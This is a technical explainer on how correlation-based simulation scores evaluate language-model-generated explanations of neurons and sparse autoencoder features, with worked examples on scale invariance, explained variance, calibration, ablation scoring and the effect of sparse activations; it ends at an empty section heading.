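# What correlation-based simulation scores of neuron explanations measure and reward

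## How an explanation becomes a correlation score

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes text, each of its many internal units outputs a number, and together these numbers determine its prediction of what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to describe in plain language what individual units respond to. One unit might respond to legal terms, another to words beginning with "w". People used to write these descriptions by hand after looking through examples, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of units. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used other language models to write them.

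A machine-written description of a neuron can easily be wrong, so it needs a test. In one popular test, a second language model reads the description and guesses how active the neuron will be on each word of some new text. The researcher then compares the guesses with the neuron's actual activations, usually by computing the Pearson correlation between them. The result is the simulation score, which is 1 for perfect guesses and about 0 for uninformed ones.

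### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In most of this work, a neuron is a unit in one of the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. It outputs one number for each token, called its activation. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 MLP layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons.

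Neurons are awkward things to describe, because many of them are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from a hypothesis about why. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction (a particular weighted combination of neurons) instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the vector $x$ of a layer's activations on one token and computes a list of numbers

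$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b),$$

where $M$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ as a sum of learned directions, with the entries of $c$ as the weights. Training penalises bad reconstructions and also penalises large values in $c$, which pushes most entries to exactly zero on any given token. Each entry of $c$ is the activation of one "feature".

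Researchers hope that features are easier to describe than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues show a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes. The closest match among the layer's original dimensions also has many apostrophes among its highest activations, but its middle and lower activations are mostly on other tokens. The same scoring procedure works on both neurons and features because each outputs one number per token, so this report uses "unit" for either.

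### From activations to a score

A researcher first runs a large body of text through the model under study, records the unit's activation on every token, and keeps the excerpts where the unit was most active. Accounts of the original work differ on how much text it used. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, gives 50,000.

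Next, the explainer, a language model, receives a few of the top excerpts (five in Lee and colleagues' account) with the unit's activation written beside each token, and writes a short explanation. Raw activations are decimals, so the researcher first converts them to a simpler scale. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes setting negative values to zero, rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 10, and converting them to integers.

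In the simulation step, another model, the simulator, gets the explanation and some excerpts that the explainer never saw, without their activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. In the original implementation, the prompt also includes a note that most activations will be 0. The simulator assigns a probability to each integer, and the score uses the probability-weighted average. A simulator that puts 60% on 0 and 40% on 5 has therefore predicted 2, though the average is usually not a whole number. Averaging is a sensible way to keep the simulator's uncertainty, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both had to simulate with versions of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface did not supply those probabilities for GPT-4.

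The test uses little text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that the original test used five to ten excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues used ten 64-token fragments per feature, or 640 tokens in total. Half of the fragments were highly activating and half were random, which is called top-and-random sampling.

Finally, the researcher joins all the excerpts into one long series and correlates the predicted activations with the true ones, rather than correlating within each excerpt and averaging the results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) checked this on OpenAI's public data by recomputing a single pooled correlation from GPT-4's stored predictions. The result matched the published score to within $2 \times 10^{-15}$ for all 400 neurons tested. A simulator can therefore raise its pooled score by telling excerpts with high activation from those with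 low activation, as well as by picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. On the same data, an idealised predictor that worked only at the level of whole excerpts outscored GPT-4, so a pooled score alone cannot establish that the simulator got the individual tokens right.

### The Pearson correlation

Write $a_i$ for the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for the two averages over all the test tokens. The Pearson correlation is

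$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

For each token, the true activation's deviation from its own average is multiplied by the simulated activation's deviation from its own average. The product is positive when both activations lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The numerator is the sum of these products. The denominator measures how much each series varies on its own, and dividing by it keeps the result between −1 and 1. Equivalently, the correlation is the covariance of the two series divided by the product of their standard deviations.

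A value of 1 means the points $(s_i, a_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line. Zero means there is no linear relationship, and a negative value means the simulator tended to predict higher activations where the unit's actual activations were lower. If either series never varies, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

In an invented example, a unit is strongly active on the third of six tokens and weakly active on the fifth. The simulator predicts the strong activation but misses the weak one. The actual and simulated activations both happen to average 1.67.

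| Token | True | Simulated | True minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 6.33 | 8.33 | 52.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.67 | −0.56 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 2.78 |

The products sum to 63.33. The squared deviations sum to 51.33 for the true series and 83.33 for the simulated one, so

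$$r = \frac{63.33}{\sqrt{51.33 \times 83.33}} \approx 0.97.$$

That is a very high score for a simulator that missed one of the unit's two activations. Most of it comes from the third token, which contributes 52.78 of the 63.33 in the numerator.

The score depends on the strength of the predicted activations as well as their location. If the simulator puts its single 10 on the fifth token instead of the third, $r$ drops to about 0.05, because the unit's activation is only 2 on the fifth token but 8 on the third. If the simulator predicts 10 on both, it identifies every active token and no others, yet $r$ is about 0.81, lower than when it predicted 10 on the third alone, because it predicts the same value for activations of 2 and 8.

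### Where the score came from

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with the simulation and scoring. The team used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

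OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the company described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10, and lower scores in deeper layers and in larger models. Lee and colleagues used a different simulator and also found low scores, averaging about 0.12 for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 explained with the original prompt.

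The activations behind these scores were also slightly off. In August 2023 OpenAI reported, in a notice added to its code's documentation (copied on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms), that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of their activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output) instead of the original. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than about 0.17.

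Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, by a wide margin in early layers and by very little in the last one. Scores for individual features were still mixed. Among the first few features from one layer, the explanation "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its simulated activations had a slight negative correlation with the real ones.

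### The score in 2025 and 2026

The score is still in use, with newer models in each role. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measure faithfulness as the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text, as in the 2023 definition. Their simulator is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They write several explanations for each neuron, one per concept, and revise each using its score. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the revisions raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508. These numbers can't be compared with the GPT-2 averages above, because Liu and colleagues picked the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer and scored each explanation against only the part of the neuron's behaviour it covers.

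van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, include simulation among four automatic measures of how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are, with Google's Gemini Flash as the scoring model and $r = 0$ as the chance level.

Other groups have kept the correlation but changed what goes into it, so the Pearson correlations reported in two papers can measure rather different things. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, scored neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. Their simulator for images is a segmentation program that outlines the object the explanation names. Patches inside the outline get a predicted activation of 1 and the rest get 0, so the predictions have no gradations of strength. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies medical search, the predicting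 model gives one probability that a feature fires on an entire text, and the actual activation is recorded only as yes or no. Each feature has at most three positive and three negative texts, so the correlation uses at most six points, compared with several hundred tokens in Cunningham and colleagues' version.

### What the score is meant to test

Simulation rests on the idea that someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict when it will be active, and how strongly, on text they have not seen. An explanation that conveys this understanding should let a competent reader make the same predictions. Withholding the test text from the explainer matters because otherwise an explanation that merely listed the excerpts the explainer was shown would score very well.

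There is good evidence that scores depend on what the explanation says. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* ran a simulator called Jev on GPT-4's explanations, then shuffled them so that neurons had the wrong ones. The shuffled explanations scored 0.017 on average, compared with 0.185 for the correct explanations on a subset of 100 neurons. Bills and colleagues worried that a model might write explanations that another model could use but a person could not. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills's team checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

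The score also depends on the simulator. A good explanation gets a low score if the simulator misinterprets it or cannot detect the pattern it describes. Atkinson and Feucht note that simulation in the original work improved with simulator size but did not reach human performance. A low score can therefore result from a poor explanation, a poor simulator, or a unit that has no short description.

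The score also doesn't measure what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron could signal to the rest of the network that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. "Activates on periods" predicts the activations equally well in both cases, so it gets the same score. The summary also warns that because the explanations describe a correlation and not the mechanism that produces it, even a high-scoring one could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to test it.

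Bills and colleagues also had a measure that involves the model's output, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift. A simulation scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it shifts the predictions as much as replacing the activations with their average would. Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the gold standard of the two measures, but it takes more compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. Even ablation scoring would not settle the case of the period neuron, because accurate simulated activations would leave the model's output intact whether the neuron was handling capital letters or counting sentences.

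## Scale, offset and explained variance

A simulator predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, but a unit's real activations can have any range. One unit might peak at 2 and another at 30, and an explanation such as "legal terms" doesn't specify the range. The correlation can be 1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the scale or baseline of the predictions. This is convenient, since the predictions have no natural units, but it also means that a high correlation doesn't show that the predictions are close to the real activations. Explained variance, which measures how close they are, has a simple mathematical relationship to the correlation.

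### Why scale and offset drop out

Take any simulation $s_i$ and change it to $s'_i = \alpha s_i + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\beta$ is any constant. The average changes in the same way, to $\alpha\bar s + \beta$, so each token's deviation from the average becomes

$$s'_i - \bar s' = (\alpha s_i + \beta) - (\alpha \bar s + \beta) = \alpha (s_i - \bar s).$$

The constant $\beta$ has cancelled. With these deviations, the correlation is

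$$r' = \frac{\alpha \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\alpha\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = r,$$

because $\alpha$ cancels too. In the six-token example, the simulator predicted 10 on the third token and 0 on the rest, for a correlation of 0.97. It would get the same 0.97 for predicting 1 on the third token and 0 on the rest, or 13 on the third token and 3 on the rest. The argument works equally well for the true activations, so their units don't matter either.

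Rescaling or shifting the simulator's predictions doesn't change their correlation with the real activations, which is useful because the simulator's scale is only a convention of the prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues' prompt defines 0 as the feature not activating at all and 10 as it activating very strongly, but doesn't specify what real activation 10 corresponds to. In a comment in its released code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*), OpenAI calls the scale arbitrary and warns against reading its values as neuron activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the same score with predictions from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the result.

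OpenAI's code correlates the simulator's values with the neuron's activations on their original scale. Using the explainer's 0-to-10 integers instead would give a slightly different result, because rounding and setting negative values to zero can alter a correlation, unlike changes of scale or offset.

The wording of an explanation can therefore change without affecting its score. "Responds weakly to legal terms" and "responds strongly to legal terms" should score the same if the only difference is that the simulator predicts 3 for the first where it predicts 9 for the second. Relative strength still affects the score. If a unit responds strongly to the names of courts and weakly to the names of statutes, an explanation that reverses the two will score lower.

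The correlation also stays the same if a simulator hedges equally on every token. Suppose it spreads 10% of its probability on each token evenly over all eleven integers, whose average is 5. Each probability-weighted prediction $s$ becomes $0.9s + 0.5$, which changes only the scale and offset of the predictions.

But the constants have to be the same for every token in the test. A simulator that handles each excerpt separately could easily use the scale differently from one excerpt to the next. Suppose it sees two copies of the six-token excerpt and predicts the true activations exactly in the first, but halves them all in the second. The correlation within each excerpt is 1, but the pooled correlation is 0.93. If the simulator instead adds 5 to every true activation in the second copy, the pooled correlation falls to 0.76. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proves that as offsets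 that differ between excerpts grow, the pooled correlation approaches the correlation of the offsets alone with the true activations, however good the token-by-token predictions are.

### A test with an added constant

Some other measures of similarity do depend on the baseline. The best-known is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two series token by token, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two series:

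$$\cos(a, s) = \frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

The correlation between two series is their cosine similarity after each series' average is subtracted from it. Multiplying a series by a positive constant does not change its cosine similarity with another series, but adding a constant does.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how much this matters on a concept bottleneck model, a classifier with a layer of units that each learn to detect one named concept. They trained the model on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, and knew the right explanation for every unit because its concept was named. They scored every unit against every candidate explanation and checked whether the right pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They summarized the results with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every right pair outscores every wrong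 pair and close to 0 for random scores. They then added 1 to all the units' activations and repeated the test.

| Measure | AUPRC, original activations | AUPRC after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.8985 | 0.0443 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.8883 | 0.8883 |

Cosine similarity went from slightly better than correlation to nearly useless, while correlation and every other measure in the table stayed the same. In the paper's text, cosine similarity falls from 99.07% to 0.93%. These figures differ from those in the table, so at least one set is wrong, but both show the same collapse.

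The six-token example shows how this can happen. A simulation that predicts 10 on every token, labelled "any text" here, has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the true activations, compared with 0.97 for the simulation that picks out the third token. After adding 10 to every true activation, "any text" scores 0.97 and the third-token simulation scores 0.61. A large baseline makes the unit appear to respond to everything, so very general explanations get high cosine similarity. The third-token simulation still has a correlation of 0.97 with the true activations, while the correlation for "any text" is undefined because its predictions never vary.

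Oikarinen and colleagues criticize cosine similarity for depending on the baseline, because they argue that a hidden neuron's average activation is not functionally important. The next layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight and adds a constant, called a bias. If the neuron's activation rose by 1 on every input, a matching change in the bias would cancel the effect. Similarly, doubling a neuron's activations and halving the weights applied to them would not change the model's output. So there is a good case for ignoring both baseline and scale when the aim is to find out what a neuron responds to.

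### Reversed signs and curved distortions

The proof holds only for positive $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the numerator changes sign but the square roots in the denominator do not, so $r$ becomes $-r$. In the example, a simulator that predicts 0 on the third token and 10 on all the others scores −0.97. A negative score is appropriate here because the explanation predicts no activation where the unit is most active.

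The proof also covers only linear changes. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* notes that a nonlinear change generally alters the correlation, even if it keeps all the predictions in the same order. Simulators could easily introduce such a change. According to comments in *explanations.py*, the different activation scales in the code are not necessarily linearly related. A simulator might well saturate, predicting 10 for anything that clearly fits the explanation even though the unit's activations on those tokens vary a lot.

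How much saturation lowers the correlation depends on where it starts. Suppose a simulator would predict the six true activations perfectly but can't go above 4. It predicts 4 on the third token, half the true activation of 8, and correctly predicts 2 on the fifth. The correlation is still 0.97. If it can't go above 2, it predicts 2 on both tokens, and the correlation drops to 0.81, the same as if it had predicted 10 on both.

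There is a neat formula for complete saturation, where the simulator finds every active token but predicts the same value on all of them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* derives it for a rule that marks one position in each excerpt, but the algebra is the same for any yes-or-no prediction. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which the unit is active, and suppose its activation is 0 everywhere else. Let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the activations on the active tokens, divided by their average. Then

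$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}}.$$

In the example $p$ is 1/3, and the active values 8 and 2 have mean 5 and standard deviation 3, so $\kappa = 0.6$ and $r \approx 0.81$, as before. For a unit that is rarely active, $1-p$ is close to 1 and $r$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$, which is 0.71 if $\kappa = 1$ and 0.45 if $\kappa = 2$. A simulator that identifies every active token without false alarms can thus get a mediocre score just because it doesn't predict how strongly each one activates the unit. The simulator that Xu and colleagues used for images has this limitation because it outputs only 0 or 1.

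Whether this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. The score should fall if the explanation is meant to describe how strongly a unit responds, but if it is only meant to identify which tokens activate the unit, the score penalizes something irrelevant to that purpose.

### From correlation to explained variance

Explained variance measures how close the predicted numbers are to the true ones:

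$$EV = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - s_i)^2}{\sigma_a^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the true activations, meaning their average squared deviation from their own average. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the unit's average activation on every token scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. There is no lower limit.

StefanHex warned on the forum LessWrong that people use different definitions of "explained variance" and of its counterpart, the fraction of variance unexplained. One difference is whether they divide the error by the variance for each sample and then average the results, or average first and then divide. The formula above pools all the tokens before dividing, as the simulation score does. Dividing within each excerpt would often be impossible for a rarely active unit, because the variance is zero in any excerpt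 where the unit is inactive throughout.

To connect explained variance with the correlation, split each error into three parts:

$$a_i - s_i = (a_i - \bar a) - (s_i - \bar s) + (\bar a - \bar s).$$

Now square both sides and average over all the tokens. The two deviations each average to zero, so their products with the constant $(\bar a - \bar s)$ disappear. The product of the two deviations averages to the covariance, which is $r\sigma_a\sigma_s$ by the definition of the correlation. What remains is

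$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - s_i)^2 = \sigma_a^2 - 2r\sigma_a\sigma_s + \sigma_s^2 + (\bar a - \bar s)^2.$$

Let $k = \sigma_s/\sigma_a$ be the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the true one, and let $b = (\bar s - \bar a)/\sigma_a$ be the difference between the averages in units of the true standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_a^2$ and subtracting from 1 gives

$$EV = 2rk - k^2 - b^2.$$

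So three numbers determine the explained variance, and the correlation is only one of them. The expression is easier to read after completing the square:

$$EV = r^2 - (k - r)^2 - b^2.$$

Both subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the explained variance. If $r$ is positive, the highest possible explained variance is $r^2$, which a simulation reaches when $k = r$ and $b = 0$. This means that the simulation's mean equals the true mean and its standard deviation is $r$ times the true one.

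The best predictions vary less than the activations they predict, because a simulator that is often wrong about where the unit is active risks a large squared error whenever it predicts a value far from the average. A simulation with the same variance as the true activations has $k = 1$, and with $b = 0$ its explained variance is $2r - 1$, which is negative whenever $r$ is below 0.5. For a simulation with the right average, the explained variance is positive only if $k$ is less than $2r$. At $r = 0.3$, for instance, the predictions must have less than 60% of the true standard deviation to be more accurate than always predicting the average.

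A wrong baseline can lower explained variance just as much, especially for a rarely active unit. For example, a unit with an activation of 8 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of only about 0.80. If a simulator identifies every active token and predicts the right difference between active and inactive tokens, but adds 0.5 to every prediction, its correlation is 1 and its explained variance is about 0.61. If it adds 1 instead, the explained variance is about −0.58. An error of 1 is small on a scale from 0 to 10, but it adds up over the 99 inactive tokens for each active one.

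### Restoring the scale by calibration

Calibration replaces each prediction $s_i$ with $c\,s_i + d$, choosing $c$ and $d$ to make the squared error as small as possible. The derivation above already contains the answer. The new standard deviation should be $r\sigma_a$ and the new average should be $\bar a$, so

$$c = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}, \qquad d = \bar a - c\,\bar s.$$

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that Bills and colleagues used this formula to calibrate their simulations. The explained variance after calibration is exactly $r^2$ if the fit and the test use the same text.

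In the six-token example, $c = 0.76$ and $d = 0.4$. The calibrated simulation predicts 8 on the third token, which is its true activation, and 0.4 on each of the other five, which is the average of their true activations (four zeros and a 2). Calibration doesn't add information about which of the five has the 2, so they all get the same prediction.

| Simulation | $r$ | $k$ | $b$ | Explained variance |
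|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.97 | 1.27 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Doubled | 0.97 | 2.55 | 0.57 | −1.88 |
| Calibrated | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 |

Doubling the predictions lowers the explained variance from respectable to very poor. Calibrating either the original or the doubled predictions raises it to 0.94, which is the square of the correlation, 0.97 in every case.

Besides the correlation, OpenAI's code has fields for $R^2$ and for one minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the average absolute activation. The latter is 0.6 for the simulation as given, −0.4 for the doubled one and 0.68 for the calibrated one. Both measures depend on scale, and the code returns the correlation as the preferred score. That seems right for uncalibrated predictions, since an explained variance of −1.88 mostly reflects a mismatch in units, which the simulator was not given.

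Calibrated explained variance doesn't test that guess either, because the fit uses the true activations to give the simulator two facts about the unit that the explanation did not supply. If a researcher calibrates on one set of text and tests on another, the explained variance can't exceed the test set's $r^2$ and will usually be a little lower, because the fitted constants won't be ideal for the new text.

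Calibration can also hide a reversed sign. When $r$ is negative, $c$ is negative too, so calibration inverts the simulation. A simulator with a correlation of −0.97 would have a calibrated explained variance of 0.94, the same as one with a correlation of 0.97. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* says that OpenAI's calibration step leaves the correlation unchanged only when the fitted slope is positive. Anyone who reports $r^2$ or calibrates before scoring should first check the sign of the original correlation.

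For positive correlations, $r^2$ often gives a less favorable impression than $r$. The next table shows the best possible explained variance for four values of $r$ and the standard deviation of the errors that remain after calibration, which is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in units of the standard deviation of the true activations. The last column is for a simulation with the same mean and variance as the true activations.

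| $r$ | $r^2$ | Residual standard deviation | Explained variance with matched variance ($2r-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

A correlation of 0.5 sounds halfway to perfect, but the best calibrated predictions still have errors 87% as large as those from always guessing the average. Explaining half the variance takes a correlation of 0.71, and halving the typical error takes 0.87. Even the 0.8 that about a thousand GPT-2 XL neurons reached leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. (That is a comparison with perfect prediction, which for some units no explanation could achieve.)

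To report average explained variance over many units, a researcher has to square each unit's correlation before averaging, because squaring the average correlation can understate it. Two units that both score 0.5 have an average correlation of 0.5 and an average $r^2$ of 0.25. If one scores 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average correlation is still 0.5, but the average $r^2$ is 0.41. The average correlation of 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL therefore implies an average $r^2$ of at least 0.02, and it could be much higher if a few neurons have high scores.

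### Why ablation scoring needs the right scale

Ablation scoring replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones in the running model. The argument for ignoring scale and offset doesn't apply here, because the weights and biases that process the neuron's output don't change. If a neuron's activations normally reach 2 and the simulator predicts 10, the next layer receives a signal five times too strong, and the model's output may change a great deal even if the simulator predicts activity on exactly the right tokens.

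A rough calculation shows how close this is to explained variance. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for the ablation score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average output change with simulated activations}}{\text{average output change with the neuron's mean activation}},$$

where "output change" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose the output shifts in proportion to the error in the activation, and equally on every token. The top of the fraction is then proportional to the mean squared error and the bottom to the variance of the true activations, so the ablation score equals the explained variance, $2rk - k^2 - b^2$. Real models don't behave so simply, since some tokens are far more sensitive than others and large errors need not have proportionate effects.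 Still, the calculation suggests what can happen without calibration. With the doubled simulation from the six-token example, it predicts almost three times as much disruption as replacing the neuron with its average.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, deals with this problem in image models by explaining a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski". SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates the probability that each concept is present in an image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the simulated activation. For methods that give a single concept with no weight, the simulated activation is just a probability and can't exceed 1. The paper's example neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier, reach activations of roughly 6 to 8.5, so even the simulator's most confident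 prediction might be much too small to stand in for the neuron.

Before substituting the simulation, Oikarinen and Weng therefore change it to

$$s_{abl} = c\,s + d.$$

They choose $c$ and $d$ by gradient descent, adjusting the two numbers step by step to maximise the ablation score on a validation set. They then measure the final score on a separate test set of 10,000 images. They object to Bills and colleagues' formula because it maximises explained variance, which isn't the goal here. The formula gives errors of the same size equal weight on every input, whereas the ablation score depends on how much each error changes the model's output.

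Oikarinen and Weng compare the two approaches on neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50. Gradient descent raised the average ablation score from 0.0602 to 0.0727 for the best explanations and from 0.0092 to 0.0137 for the worst, which came from an earlier method called MILAN. Scores rose by about 15% to 49% across the five explanation methods, but the methods' ranking stayed the same. The formula therefore seems good enough for comparing methods, although the absolute scores depend noticeably on how the researcher sets the scale. The formula also takes much less computation, since the gradient descent took 100 passes over the validation data. Oikarinen and Weng think the formula is probably the better choice for earlier layers, where each pass takes more computation.

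All of these scores are close to zero, although the best explanations had an average correlation of 0.377. The paper also reports that Bills and colleagues found ablation scores very close to 0 for most language-model neurons when they tested on random text alone. Explained variance helps account for the low scores, because even a perfectly calibrated simulation with a correlation of 0.377 explains only 14% of the variance.

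Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation, as the calculation above would predict for calibrated simulations. The constant should be different, though, because they measured the absolute change in the model's loss (its error on the correct label) instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For small errors, that change is proportional to the error rather than its square. If the errors have the same shape of distribution as the activations, the predicted score is $1 - \sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about $r^2/2$ for small $r$. A correlation of 0.377 gives a predicted score of 0.074, compared with measured scores of 0.060 using the formula and 0.073 using gradient descent. The match is worse for MILAN, whose average correlation of 0.092 gives a predicted score of 0.004, compared with measured scores of 0.009 and 0.014. Some of that gap is expected because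 squaring an average correlation understates the average of the squares.

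## How zeros, near-zero values and ties shape the score

Most units are inactive on most tokens. A sparse autoencoder feature, for example, might fire on one token in a thousand. The score therefore compares two long series made up almost entirely of zeros or very small numbers, with a few large values. Those large values account for nearly all of the correlation, but the zeros also affect it by pulling both averages close to 0 and giving the simulator many chances to predict activity where there is none.

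### Which tokens supply the correlation

To standardise a series, subtract its average from every value and divide by its standard deviation. A standardised value of 2, for example, is two standard deviations above average. The correlation is the average product of the standardised values:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - \bar a}{\sigma_a}\right)\left(\frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}\right).$$

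Oikarinen and colleagues use this form in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and it shows how much each token contributes. In an invented test of 1,000 tokens, the unit fires on 10, always with strength 1, and the simulator predicts every activation perfectly. The actual and predicted activations both have an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.0995.

| Tokens | Number | Standardised value | Product for each token | Contribution to $r$ |
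|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10 | 9.95 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Inactive | 990 | −0.10 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

When a neuron fires equally strongly on every active token and the simulator predicts its activations perfectly, the active tokens together contribute $1-p$ to the correlation score and the inactive ones contribute $p$, where $p$ is the firing rate. At a firing rate of 1%, one active token contributes as much as 9,801 inactive ones.

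Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use this concentration to reduce labelling costs. They pay people to judge whether images contain the concept that an explanation names, and correlate the judgements with a neuron's activations. Labelling a whole dataset for one explanation would cost about $600, so they sample images more often when a cheap model predicts a large product, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This needs about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

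Inactive tokens can affect the score substantially. Suppose the simulator in the example also predicts 1 on ten inactive tokens. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.70, almost entirely because the standard deviation of the predictions, which is in the denominator, rises from 0.0995 to 0.14. The covariance barely changes, from 0.0099 to 0.0098.

The same arithmetic makes the score very sensitive to random mistakes by whoever makes the predictions. In the crowd-sourcing study, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered incorrectly about 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 1% of inputs and a neuron responds to exactly those inputs, a single rater with that error rate would give the correct explanation a correlation of only about 0.21. Even a 1% error rate would reduce the correlation to 0.70, because the rater has so many inactive inputs to get wrong.

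The zeros also determine what a simulator must predict to score well. On the ten active tokens alone, the correlation would measure only whether the simulator predicts which firings are stronger. With the 990 zeros added, it mainly measures whether the simulator predicts when the neuron fires. Suppose the firing strengths vary with a standard deviation of half their average, and the simulator finds all ten firings and predicts strengths with the same average and spread.

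| Correlation of strengths on the 10 active tokens | Correlation on all 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.60 |

A simulator that gets the order of the strengths exactly backwards still scores 0.60. The general formula, with $\kappa_a$ and $\kappa_s$ for the standard deviation of the true and simulated strengths divided by their averages, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them on the active tokens, is

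$$r = \frac{1-p+\rho\,\kappa_a\kappa_s}{\sqrt{(1-p+\kappa_a^2)(1-p+\kappa_s^2)}}.$$

A 2023 LessWrong post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports a similar effect for directions in a language model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Many directions had high correlations when the test pooled highly activating and random fragments of text, but correlations near zero within a single fragment. The simulator could predict which fragments would activate a direction, but not which tokens within them would.

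Since a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with knowing nothing about strength, it's poor evidence that an explanation accounts for graded responses.

### Firings of unequal strength

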